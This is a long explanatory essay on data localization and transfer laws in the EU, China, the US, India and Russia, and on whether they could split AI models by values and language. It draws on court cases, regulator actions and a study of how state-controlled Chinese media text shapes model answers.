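# Data localization rules and the values and languages of frontier AI models

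## What data localization is and why it might split AI models

Data localization is a legal duty to store or process data inside a particular country. Governments were passing such laws long before people could talk to chatbots. The laws cover company accounts, payment records, medical files, telephone logs and sometimes all personal data. Governments justify them by citing privacy, access for tax inspectors and police, national security, protection against hackers, and help for domestic industry.

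The laws also matter for AI because language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek, learn from very large amounts of text. If countries keep their data from one another and each trains models on its own data, the models might come to differ in their politics, their moral outlook and the languages they handle well. Tran (2026) states this worry most clearly in *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI*, a brief for the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank. Testing it requires defining terms carefully, because several quite different laws and products have similar names.

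### Three kinds of localization rule

There is no agreed definition of data localization. Some legal scholars count any measure that hinders the transfer of data abroad, including a tax on data exports. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), a paper for the OECD (an intergovernmental economic body of mostly rich countries), counts only explicit requirements to store or process data within a country's territory. This narrower definition is practical because one can check it against the text of a statute without guessing how firms will react. The paper sorts the rules into three types.

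- A local copy, with free transfer. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 lets a company hold its accounting records abroad as long as a copy stays in the UK.
- Local storage, with conditional transfer. Australia's law on electronic health records keeps them in the country but lets patients and registered healthcare providers reach them from overseas. The operator of the records system may also handle records abroad, for the purpose of running the system, if they contain nothing personal or identifying.
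- Local storage, with a ban on transfer or only case-by-case permission. Article 37 of China's Cybersecurity Law obliges operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store "important data" in China.

These types overlap. Chinese law allows important data to leave after a security assessment by the regulator, so it could count as conditional transfer. Del Giovane and colleagues class it as a ban because the definition of important data is so broad and the standard so ambiguous. India's rule on payment data, which they also class as a ban, is a clearer example of one. IISD's *Data and Digital Trade Law* (2026), from a Canadian-based think tank on sustainable development, points out that conditional storage is in practice a ban for any firm that cannot meet the condition.

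If a rule only requires a copy of the data to stay in the country, a developer abroad can still train on another copy. Only stricter rules can keep data out of a foreign training set.

Storing data locally is one of several ways to make sure a government can inspect them, and some governments now require only access. Until 2015, Denmark required firms to keep their books in the country, with conditions for storage abroad. It now requires only that the authorities can access the books from Denmark. Del Giovane and colleagues found 12 such access rules in force by 2022.

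### What localization is not

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets conditions on transferring personal data out of Europe, so it is easily mistaken for a localization law. Firms may send data to countries whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate, or use safeguards such as approved contract clauses. A firm that does either need not keep a copy in Europe. OECD's *Data localisation trends and challenges* likewise states that the usual conditions in privacy laws do not necessarily amount to localization. These conditions can still have a similar effect. As IISD notes, the GDPR helped persuade global technology firms to build data centres in Ireland, though low Irish corporate taxes also helped.

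According to OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), transfer conditions mostly protect personal data across the whole economy, while localization rules more often target particular sectors, such as payments or telecommunications. Only 14% of localization measures aim directly at personal data.

Data residency is a cloud provider's commercial promise to keep a customer's data in a chosen place, whether or not any law requires it. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University survey, describes the limits of this promise. A 2018 US statute, the CLOUD Act, requires firms to give American authorities lawful access to data wherever it is stored. Microsoft lets some customers hold their own encryption keys outside its cloud, and both Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight certain foreign orders in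 court. The survey observes that by making such promises, the companies implicitly admit that American jurisdiction still reaches them.

Content rules govern what a model may learn from or say, regardless of where the data are stored. China has a well-developed set, including a standard for training data and a ban on generated content that violates "core socialist values". A company could obey every localization law and still break a content rule, or the reverse. The distinction matters because a difference between Chinese and American models could come from either kind of law.

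"Sovereign AI" is a looser term than any of these. Meinhardt and colleagues found that people use it for national language-model projects, domestic chip manufacturing and localization rules themselves. Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, told an audience in Paris in November 2023 that every country needed its own sovereign AI. By June 2026, Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", which are ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries. Most of the smaller companies selling sovereign AI build on foreign technology. A more useful term is "national model", meaning one that a country builds or adapts with the stated aim of serving its own language, law or culture. Galvez (2026) reported in *Singapore, Philippines, Thailand caution against broad data localization* that privacy regulators from those three countries said digital sovereignty does not require broad localization.

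### How many rules there are

The latest reliable count under the narrow definition dates from early 2023, when Del Giovane and colleagues found 96 measures in force across 40 countries, plus four in draft. Nearly half had appeared after 2015, and more than two thirds combined local storage with a ban on transfer. Such bans make up 91% of measures outside the OECD and 35% among OECD members. OECD/WTO reported that the number of measures kept rising until 2024 but gave no new total, and IISD still relied on the 2023 paper in April 2026.

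Other counts are much higher. *Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices* (Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler, 2025) covers 146 countries as of 2023. It lists 168 measures: 106 that ban transfers or require local processing, 44 that require a local copy and 18 that require using or building local infrastructure. It also counts 141 conditional transfer regimes, many of them similar to the GDPR. Including those as localization brings the total to 309, more than three times the OECD figure for about the same date. ITIF (2021), an American technology-policy think tank with a broad definition, counted 144 measures in 62 countries.

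Differences in definition explain much of the gap, and differences in which countries are included explain some of the rest. Drafting also matters. OECD/WTO warn that one country may put a dozen requirements into a single statute while its neighbour spreads them across a dozen. The laws also keep changing. Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* records that Bangladesh amended its data residency requirement in February 2026, months after adopting the original ordinance.

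I would not put much weight on the totals in any case, if the question is about AI.

A tally of localization rules gives a rule on gambling records the same weight as a ban that covers every citizen's personal data. The kind of data covered matters more than the number of rules. In the OECD inventory, the five largest categories are personal data, business records, financial data, public-sector data and telecommunications data. Public web pages, the main training data for language models, are not among them.

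### Where a model's languages and values come from

Developers build a language model in stages, and a government that wants to influence the result can reach each stage by different means.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text: trillions of words from web pages, books, computer code and other sources. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. In symbols, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

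$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. With several sources of text, the quantity to reduce is roughly a weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k L_k(\theta)$, where $L_k$ is the average loss per token on source $k$ and $w_k$ is that source's share of the mix. A localization rule can act on pretraining only through those shares, by pushing $w_k$ toward zero for a source that a developer cannot reach.

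A model's skill in a language depends fairly directly on that language's share of the training data. A model trained on little Khmer will usually write it poorly, although some of what a model learns carries over from one language to others. Developers can improve a weak language later through continued pretraining, which means training an existing model on more text, often in one language.

Values are less straightforward, because pretraining text is full of opinions and the model learns to imitate all of them. It can continue a party newspaper's editorial or a dissident's blog. Each source's share of the text affects which opinions the model produces most readily. But a source with a tiny share overall can dominate a subject that few others cover, such as the politics of one province, so losing even a small amount of data may do harm.

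In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, collect ratings of its answers from people or other models, and train it toward the answers that score well. This takes far less data than pretraining, but it largely determines how the model responds by default, including what it refuses, what tone it takes and how it handles contested questions. A company can do all of this with material written by its own staff and without a national store of data, so a localization law need not affect this stage.

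The operator's standing instructions, often called a system prompt, come last. The operator places this text before every conversation. It takes effect immediately, without changing the model's parameters, and can differ by country. Many services also add a separate filter that blocks certain answers. The same model may therefore answer a question when a researcher downloads and runs it, but decline that question in a company's app. Experiments on the app measure something different from experiments on the downloaded model, which is easy to miss when comparing studies.

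### What researchers measure when they measure "values"

In this research, "values" means a pattern in a model's answers. Nobody has to suppose that the model believes anything. Three measures are common.

The refusal rate is the share of a set of questions that a model declines to answer. It is easy to count, but it cannot distinguish refusals learned in post-training from those caused by a filter the operator added afterwards. In a favorability comparison, a judge, either a person or another model, reads two answers to the same question and picks the one that is kinder to a given government. This method detects slant in answers that look cooperative, but the judge's own slant affects the results. A third approach is to give the model survey questions and compare its answers with those of each country's respondents. The questions can come from the World Values Survey, for example, which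 asks people in many countries about religion, family and authority. Small changes in the wording, the order of the options or the language of the question can change the answers.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same model. A model that answered every question about a government and praised it every time would have a refusal rate of zero and a very high favorability score. So the claim that a model has "Chinese values" or "American values" is testable only if it specifies the measure, the language and the version of the model.

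### The argument and its five premises

Tran, a former deputy director at the International Monetary Fund, compares three jurisdictions. The EU protects personal data and polices disinformation. China filters information entering the country and vets information leaving it. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and the Trump administration regards fact-checking as censorship. Tran expects these regimes to produce datasets that differ and eventually contradict each other. A model trained only on nationally approved data, in what Tran calls "ideological data silos", would then repeat its home country's view of rival countries.

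Tran argues that training on all the data together would not solve the problem, because the data would still contain the contradictions, and cleaning cannot remove differences that governments put there on purpose. Countries without their own models would import the biases of American or Chinese ones. Tran fears that people and governments relying on such models would trust each other less, and that biased output in military command could contribute to unintended escalation.

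Tran does not number the steps. Written out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The rules keep data inside a jurisdiction. Bans on transfer may do so; a duty to keep a local copy does not.
2. Developers would otherwise have used those data for training. This is more plausible for forum posts than for tax files.
3. The mix of training data shapes a model's values and languages, and later stages of training do not simply override it.
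4. Countries have the means to train their own models: chips, electricity, engineers and money.
5. Shared base models and shared text do not erase the differences. Many developers draw on much the same public web, and a national project can start from a foreign open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download and retrain.

The brief supports these premises unevenly. Its most detailed examples for the second premise come from India: a framework for sharing financial data across 2.2 billion bank accounts, a health system with 780 million linked medical records, and a payment network that handles up to 20 billion transactions a month. By Tran's description, the payment data went into credit scoring and fraud detection, and the health services support diagnostic tools. These uses are valuable, but a model that scores loans doesn't answer questions about political topics such as Taiwan.

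Tran acknowledges doubts about the fourth premise. South Korea has pledged 100 trillion won (about $68.5 billion) to its AI plans, and Brazil has budgeted 23 billion reais (about $4.4 billion), partly for models in Brazilian Portuguese. But leading in every part of the AI supply chain would cost trillions of dollars. Tran concedes that many countries depend on cloud services and models from American and Chinese companies, and says it is "unclear" whether national data rules are enough for sovereignty.

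Even a strict localization rule only stops data from leaving a country. Foreign text can still come in, so a local developer can train on the world's web pages as well as local data. The rule leaves foreign models with less local material, but it does not by itself create a silo at home. That would also take something like a national firewall or a content rule, and Tran's account of the silos doesn't separate localization from transfer restrictions and control of the internet. If Chinese models answer political questions differently from American ones, that alone will not show that localization contributed.

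The conclusion could therefore be true even if the argument for it fails. Models might differ by country because of post-training, content rules or the habits of the companies that make them, and might still differ if every localization law were repealed. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the data a localization rule holds back and one without it, and compare their answers. Tran's brief is a conceptual argument and reports no tests of models. Its main claim is only that fragmented data "could lead to" antagonistic AI.

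## Which training data the transfer rules reach

The first two premises are that the rules keep data inside a jurisdiction and that developers would otherwise have trained on those data. Statutes and court records can largely settle both. The most important rules are those of the European Union, China, the United States, India and Russia.

Rules on location govern where data may be kept and who abroad may receive it. They are separate from rules on lawful use, which govern whether a company may process the data for a given purpose at all, wherever its computers are. A developer in Paris that has no right to train on a hospital's records does not gain that right by keeping its computers in Paris. Some of the best-known clashes between AI companies and privacy regulators are about lawful use, although they look like disputes about borders.

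### When Europe counts a copy as a transfer

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person, out of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). A transfer requires an adequacy finding or safeguards such as standard contract clauses. Narrow exceptions apply, for instance where the person explicitly consents.

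The regulation never defines "transfer", and for AI training a good deal depends on the definition. The working test comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) set three conditions:

1. The exporter is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
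2. The exporter sends the data, or otherwise makes them available, to a separate organisation, which either decides how to use them or processes them on someone else's behalf.
3. That recipient is outside the EEA, even if the GDPR already binds it.

If any condition fails, Chapter V does not apply, though the rest of the GDPR may. The EDPB gives the example of Maria, who lives in Rome and types her address into the website of a foreign clothing shop that targets European customers. This is not a transfer, because she provides the data herself. By the same reasoning, a European who types a question into a chatbot run directly from California makes no transfer. Nor does a company that moves data to its own servers abroad without giving another organisation access. But showing data on a screen abroad is a transfer if the viewer works for a separate company. Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530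 million in May 2025, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely.

Scraping, the automated copying of web pages, supplies much of the text for pretraining, and it fits this test badly. A footnote in the EDPB guidelines cites *Lindqvist*, a 2003 case in which the EU's top court found no transfer where someone had published personal data on a website with a European host. So when an American developer's crawler copies a Spanish newspaper's site, there is a good argument that no transfer takes place, since the newspaper sent nothing to anyone in particular. This isn't settled, because *Lindqvist* interpreted an older directive and the guidelines don't analyze scraping. A French developer that scrapes the same site and rents computers in Virginia clearly exports personal data to its cloud provider. On this reading, Chapter V burdens European developers more than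 American ones, while the argument about data silos depends on roughly the reverse.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July, deal with the use of scraped data. They have sections on legal basis, data-protection principles and sensitive data, but none on transfers. Under the draft, a company that relies on "legitimate interest" as its legal basis must have a lawful and real interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The draft recommends precise collection criteria, filters for certain categories of data, and leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping. The text may still change, as the comment period ran until 30 October, according to *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026).

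### The framework for sending data to the United States

The legal position is stable for now for transfers to the United States, the most important destination. In July 2023 the Commission decided that American companies protect data adequately if they join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul that decision, and the court refused on 3 September 2025. The press release, *Proteção de dados* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), confirms that the United States ensured adequate protection on the date of the Commission's decision, but leaves open whether it still does.

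Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) sets out four grounds. Two concern whether the American court that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance has independent judges and whether it counts as a tribunal established by law. The other two concern bulk collection by US intelligence agencies without prior authorisation and the president's power to update the purposes of bulk collection in secret.

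The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026, when *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) put the number of participating organisations at more than 3,700. Only the European Commission or an EU court can end the framework, and neither has, though some headlines suggest otherwise. noyb, the campaign group of Max Schrems, whose lawsuits ended both earlier EU-US agreements, titled a post *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. The post refers to *Trump v. Slaughter*, which upheld the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The worry is reasonable because the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC as an independent enforcer, and the EDPB asked for a review in July.

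Duball reported that a Commission official told a privacy conference that the ruling does not affect other transfer tools, such as standard clauses. That reassurance applies to the dispute over the trade agency, but not to Latombe's appeal. If the Court of Justice found American bulk surveillance incompatible with European rights, companies using standard clauses would face the same objection, because the same agencies could access their data.

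The last gap between EU-US data transfer agreements did not keep European text out of American models, though it may have affected payroll and advertising data. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the previous agreement, Privacy Shield, on 16 July 2020, and no replacement existed for almost three years. During that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, both fluent in the main European languages. Italy's regulator halted ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, but its complaints concerned the legal basis for training, inaccurate answers, missing information for users and the lack of age checks.

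### China's thresholds

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 provides three ways to send personal information abroad: a security assessment by the national internet regulator, a standard contract, or certification by an approved body. Under Article 40, the law's localization rule, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle personal information above a set volume must store in China the personal information they collect there, and they need a security assessment before sending it abroad.

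The Data Security Law, also from 2021, covers "important data", which need not be about people. The regulator's definition includes any data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or altered. Del Giovane and colleagues treated this regime as a ban because the category was so vague, but they wrote before the regulator eased the rules in March 2024. A company may now assume that its data are not "important" unless an authority has told it otherwise or published a list that includes them.

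The 2024 provisions also set thresholds for companies outside critical infrastructure, based on how many people's information a company has exported since 1 January of that year. A company can export ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people without using any of the three routes. From 100,000 to 1 million people it needs a contract or certification, and above 1 million it needs an assessment. Sensitive information, such as medical and financial records, usually requires a contract or certification even for one person, and an assessment from 10,000 people. Information that a company brings in from abroad, processes in China and sends out again is exempt if the company adds no Chinese personal information or important data.

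Records from ten thousand patients make a small dataset for AI training, so these rules still bind anyone who wants Chinese records in bulk. They restrict public text much less. If a foreign crawler copies a Chinese web page, no Chinese company is exporting anything, so there is no obvious party for the three routes to bind. The law also allows companies to process information that is already public, within a "reasonable" scope, unless the person it concerns objects. Censorship and closed apps probably limit the Chinese text a foreign developer can gather more than export law does.

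### The American rule on bulk data

The United States has no general transfer law, but since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted certain dealings with China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and with companies and people under their control. It covers particular kinds of data about Americans once the volume over twelve months passes a threshold:

- genomic data on more than 100 people
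- biometric identifiers on more than 1,000 people, or precise location data from more than 1,000 devices
- health or financial data on more than 10,000 people
- combinations of ordinary identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers, on more than 100,000 people

The rule bans selling or licensing such data to the listed countries. It allows vendor, employment and investment agreements if the parties meet federal security requirements. It still applies if the data is encrypted or has names removed. American companies can otherwise store their data wherever they like.

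For language models, the exclusions matter more. The rule excludes data lawfully available to the public in government records or widely distributed media. A developer in Hangzhou can therefore train on American newspapers, forums and court opinions without falling under the rule.

The Justice Department's rule includes a worked example about AI. An American company trains a chatbot on bulk health data about Americans, and the chatbot can reproduce the data when prompted. The company then sells access worldwide, including to customers in the listed countries. The department treats this as a prohibited sale of data if the company knows, or should know, that customers can extract the data. None of the other four regimes has an equally explicit provision treating access to a model as an export of its training data.

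### India's blacklist and Russia's first copy

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets data go to any country unless the government restricts transfers there under section 16, so it is not the general localization law that some accounts describe. The 2025 Rules also let the government set conditions on making data available to foreign states and designate types of personal data that the largest or riskiest companies must keep in India. The power to designate data could produce real localization, depending on how the government uses it. Under the timetable published in November 2025, the main duties take effect in May 2027.

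The Act leaves stricter rules for particular sectors in place, including the central bank's 2018 order that payment companies store payment data only in India. It does not apply to personal data that people have published themselves, and its example is someone blogging her views. A newspaper article about a third person is not clearly exempt.

Russia regulates where personal data are first stored. Since 2015, companies that collect Russian citizens' personal data have had to record and store them in databases in Russia. Many complied while running a parallel database abroad. Since 1 July 2025, an amendment has prohibited companies, with limited exceptions, from using a foreign database when they collect the data. They may still send a copy abroad later, after notifying the regulator, which can refuse. A foreign chatbot that writes a Russian user's first message straight to a foreign server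 therefore conflicts with the rule, even though the same act would not count as a transfer in Europe.

### Four kinds of data from collection to release

The table covers four kinds of data about a country's residents. In each case, a company in that country collects the data and copies it to a training cluster (a large group of linked computers) that a separate company owns abroad. A developer then releases the model's weights. In the American column, the foreign company is Chinese and buys or licenses the data. The Indian column describes the law once it is fully in force.

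"Use" means a rule on lawful use applies, "storage" means the first copy must stay in the country, and "transfer" means the data can go abroad only if a condition is met.

| Data and step | EU | China | US bulk-data rule | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News page, collection | Use | Use | None | Use, unless people published their own data | Use; storage unclear |
| News page, copy abroad | Transfer | Transfer, from 100,000 people | None | Open by default | Notice to regulator |
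| Hospital record, collection | Use, stricter for health | Use, stricter; storage for some firms | None | Use | Use and storage |
| Hospital record, copy abroad | Transfer | Transfer; assessment from 10,000 people | Ban above 10,000 people | Open by default | Notice to regulator |
| Bank record, collection | Use | Use, stricter; storage for some firms | None | Use; storage for payment data | Use and storage |
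| Bank record, copy abroad | Transfer | Transfer; assessment from 10,000 people | Ban above 10,000 people | Ban for payment data | Notice to regulator |
| Chat log, collection | Use | Use; storage for some firms | None | Use | Use and storage |
| Chat log, copy abroad | Transfer | Transfer, from 100,000 people, or fewer if sensitive | Ban only for listed data in bulk | Open by default | Notice to regulator |
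| Weights from news pages, release | GDPR, if personal data can come out | Unsettled | None | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Weights from the other data, release | GDPR, if personal data can come out | Unsettled | Ban, if listed data in bulk can come out | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The rules are strictest for hospital and bank records and loosest for public text. A general-purpose model needs enormous amounts of ordinary prose, which the open web supplies, and gains little from millions of account statements. A medical model would gain from hospital records, and so might a general model in a language with little text online. For most data, though, the stricter the transfer rules are, the less developers need the data.

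Chat logs are the main exception, because they contain personal data and their real questions and reactions are useful in post-training. Several leading developers train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out. Public posts on social networks are another exception, especially when the developer owns the network and can access posts that outside crawlers cannot.

### Whether a model's weights are personal data

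The last rows of the table depend on whether a language model stores personal data, a question European regulators have answered differently. In July 2024, Hamburg's privacy regulator argued in a discussion paper that a model does not, since its weights encode statistical relations between fragments of words. That September, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB for a common view.

Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous depends on the model. It is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract the personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain them through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. This test is probably harder for an open-weight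 model to pass, because an attacker who has downloaded the weights can try as often as they like and no company can monitor or block them.

The opinion gives developers little certainty. Lölfing, a lawyer who reviewed it in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might", and expected national regulators to diverge. In 2026 the EDPB also published a draft for comment, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*.

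The EDPB also considered models trained unlawfully. If personal data remain in the weights, another company that deploys the model should check how the developer obtained the data. If the developer has since anonymized the model and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the original breach should not affect that operation.

This matters for the silo argument because weights can cross a border even when the records they were trained on cannot. A hospital group could let a foreign developer train a model on its premises and leave with only the weights. If the weights count as personal data, transfer rules may apply to them. If they don't, the developer can take what the model learned abroad, and localization has only determined where the training took place. Localization also gives little protection against a model that leaks its training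 data. *Cross-Border Data Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* (Handapangoda, 2026) points out that keeping records in one country does not stop a model that has memorised some of them from revealing them to users worldwide.

### The Meta cases were about use

Meta's attempt to train on Europeans' posts comes closest to supporting the second premise. In mid-2024 the company told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would train its AI on their public posts. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan. Meta objected that without this data its models would not properly understand Europe's regional languages, cultures or trending topics, and Europeans would get a second-rate product.

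The dispute concerned legitimate interest, notice to users and their ability to object, so training in Ireland would not have resolved it. Nobody needed to decide whether the posts could be sent to the United States, and by then the Data Privacy Framework was available for such transfers.

The EDPB accepted in a December 2024 opinion that legitimate interest can be a basis for training. In April 2025, Meta announced that it would go ahead with training on adults' public posts and comments and their conversations with its AI assistant, and it offered an objection form. On 23 May, a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the plan, and training began a few days later. The pause had lasted less than a year, and the data went into Meta's models along with everyone else's.

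Meta's claim about languages and culture is plausible, but the company had an obvious interest in making it. Meta did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the posts, so it is unclear how much they changed the model. The episode does show that a major developer wanted local data badly enough to argue with regulators over it.

Brazil followed a similar course faster, and again no rule on data location was at issue. On 2 July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' posts, with a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) if it didn't comply. The authority objected to Meta's legal basis for the training, its unclear information, the obstacles to opting out and the use of children's data. Meta switched off its generative AI features in the country later that month. At the end of August the authority lifted the ban after Meta agreed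 to notify users, simplify the objection form and exclude minors' data.

These disputes fit the way Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Europe's main regulator of technology companies, describes its work. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025, a voluntary process that lets it influence a product before launch. The document groups its observations on AI under transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children, and automated decisions, with no heading for international transfers.

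On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a negotiating position that would loosen the rules on use and open personal data to AI training, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. If something like it becomes law, European data will reach foreign models more easily, even without a change to Chapter V.

### DeepSeek and transfers to China

The location of data has been a central issue in the cases against DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. DeepSeek told users in its privacy policy that it kept their data in China. On 30 January, Italy's regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that European law did not apply to it.

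In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She found that DeepSeek had not shown that Europeans' data had equivalent protection in China. In the EDPB's example, Maria makes no transfer when she gives her details to a foreign shop, but if the shop hires another firm outside Europe to process her order, passing her data to that firm is a transfer. The commissioner's case against DeepSeek resembles the second situation, since she pointed to companies in China that process data on DeepSeek's behalf.

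South Korea's privacy regulator reached a comparable finding. New downloads of DeepSeek's app stopped in February 2025 while the regulator investigated. In April it concluded that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The data included the text of prompts, which went to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The regulator told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had passed on. By then DeepSeek had let users opt out of having their chats used for training, and downloads resumed that month.

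All three authorities acted on data that flowed from users to a running service. They did not ask where DeepSeek's pretraining text had come from, and their orders did not restrict the model itself. Anyone in Rome, Berlin or Seoul could still download the weights and run them locally without sending chat logs to China. The orders could keep some European and Korean conversations out of DeepSeek's later training, but they could not remove the European and Korean text already in its models.

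### One global model, regional versions or withdrawal

A developer facing all these regimes can train one model for the whole world and leave out any data that some country's law puts off limits. It can instead make regional versions, each with data the others lack, or stay out of a market.

The economics favour the single model. Training at the frontier is very expensive, while serving the finished model to another country costs little by comparison. Let $C_r$ be the cost of a separate version for region $r$, and $G_r$ the extra profit from including data that only this version may use. The developer will make the version only if

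$$G_r > C_r.$$

The cost $C_r$ of a full pretraining run is so high that training on one country's restricted records would seldom bring in enough to cover it. Continued pretraining or post-training costs far less, so if regional versions appear, they will probably differ in those later stages.

Location rules also allow a company to offer a single model in every country. They forbid sending certain data abroad, but none of them requires a developer to train on anything, so a company can comply with all of them at once by leaving out the restricted data. It doesn't have to apply the strictest standard to everyone's data. For example, it can drop Indian payment records and keep Indian newspapers. The likely result is one model, used everywhere, that knows somewhat less about the places with the tightest rules. That is a loss for those places, but it would not produce the rival national outlooks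 that Tran describes.

Rules on lawful use can put more pressure on developers than transfer rules do, and Meta has responded to them in several ways. It kept its AI assistant out of the EU during 2024, then launched a limited version there in March 2025 that it said it had not trained on European users' data. In May it began training on those users' posts. In Brazil it withdrew its AI features for some weeks and then restored them. It has also released open-weight models that can handle images, but their licences exclude companies and individuals based in the EU, which Meta attributed to regulatory uncertainty. Withdrawal leaves room for local competitors, so it could indirectly encourage national models, whatever data those competitors use.

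A developer can satisfy every location rule with a single model by leaving data out. But if two governments' content rules demand opposite answers to the same question, a developer that wants to operate under both needs different versions of the model, or at least different filters.

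## How a state's control of its media reaches foreign models

The third premise is that the mix of training text shapes a model's values, and that later training does not simply override it. The best evidence comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six studies published in *Nature* in May. The researchers mostly tested American models, which the Chinese government does not regulate, to see whether a government that controls its own press also changes how foreign models answer questions about that government. It probably does, but the text reached those models over an open web, which complicates the argument about data silos.

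The researchers use "state-coordinated media" to mean news that a government scripts or selects. China is a useful case because its central authorities send newspapers scripts to print, which makes the wording traceable. The researchers combined about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had attributed to such scripts with about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought.

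### State text in an open training set

OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text in 167 languages. It comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The Chinese part of CulturaX holds nearly 190 million documents.

For each document they counted every run of five consecutive words. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the counts of run $i$ in two documents, the similarity of the two is

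$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},$$

which is 0 if they share no run and 1 if they contain the same runs in the same proportions. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Pages mentioning football or the weather matched at about that rate. Pages naming political leaders or institutions matched at rates from 3.3% to 24%, the highest being for plenary meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

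The researchers' best-known comparison, 41 documents that share some wording with state media for every one from Chinese Wikipedia, somewhat overstates the result because it counts only pages hosted by Wikipedia itself. When the researchers matched Wikipedia's text by the same method they had used for state media, the ratio fell to about 12.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and most shared only some passages with a state article. Official wording had spread across the ordinary Chinese web, so a developer could not remove it just by blocking state outlets. The blocklist would also be long. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that Common Crawl held content from 325 of 326 Chinese government and state-media domains.

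### Phrases that commercial models can complete

To find out whether commercial models had trained on similar text, the team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. A continuation counted as memorized if changing fewer than about 40% of its characters would produce the real ending. By this measure, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorized between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

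Political slogans are repetitive, so Waight and colleagues checked whether a model could guess their endings without having seen them. They counted how many ways each opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6% of the state openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, many of which came from boilerplate such as copyright notices. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess. The test shows that the official wording was in the models' training data, though a model can complete a slogan without giving answers that favor the party behind it.

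### Adding state text to a small model

Training a large model twice, with and without state text, would have cost too much. The team instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with different Chinese text:

- scripted news
- unscripted news, still under state control, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
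- general web pages from CulturaX, leaving out any that resembled state-coordinated media

Every version then went through the same short post-training, mostly in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with the base model's on 144 prompts about China, all in Chinese. After further training on 6,400 examples from scripted news, GPT-4o rated the new version's answers more favorable to China almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At 512 tokens or fewer per example, the added text came to at most about 3.3 million tokens, compared with two trillion in Llama 2's original pretraining.

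The 80% measures only how often the answers were kinder. One example gives some idea of how much kinder they were. The researchers asked the base model and the versions trained on 64,000 examples whether China is an autocracy. The base model and the version trained on general web pages said it is. The version trained on unscripted news called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

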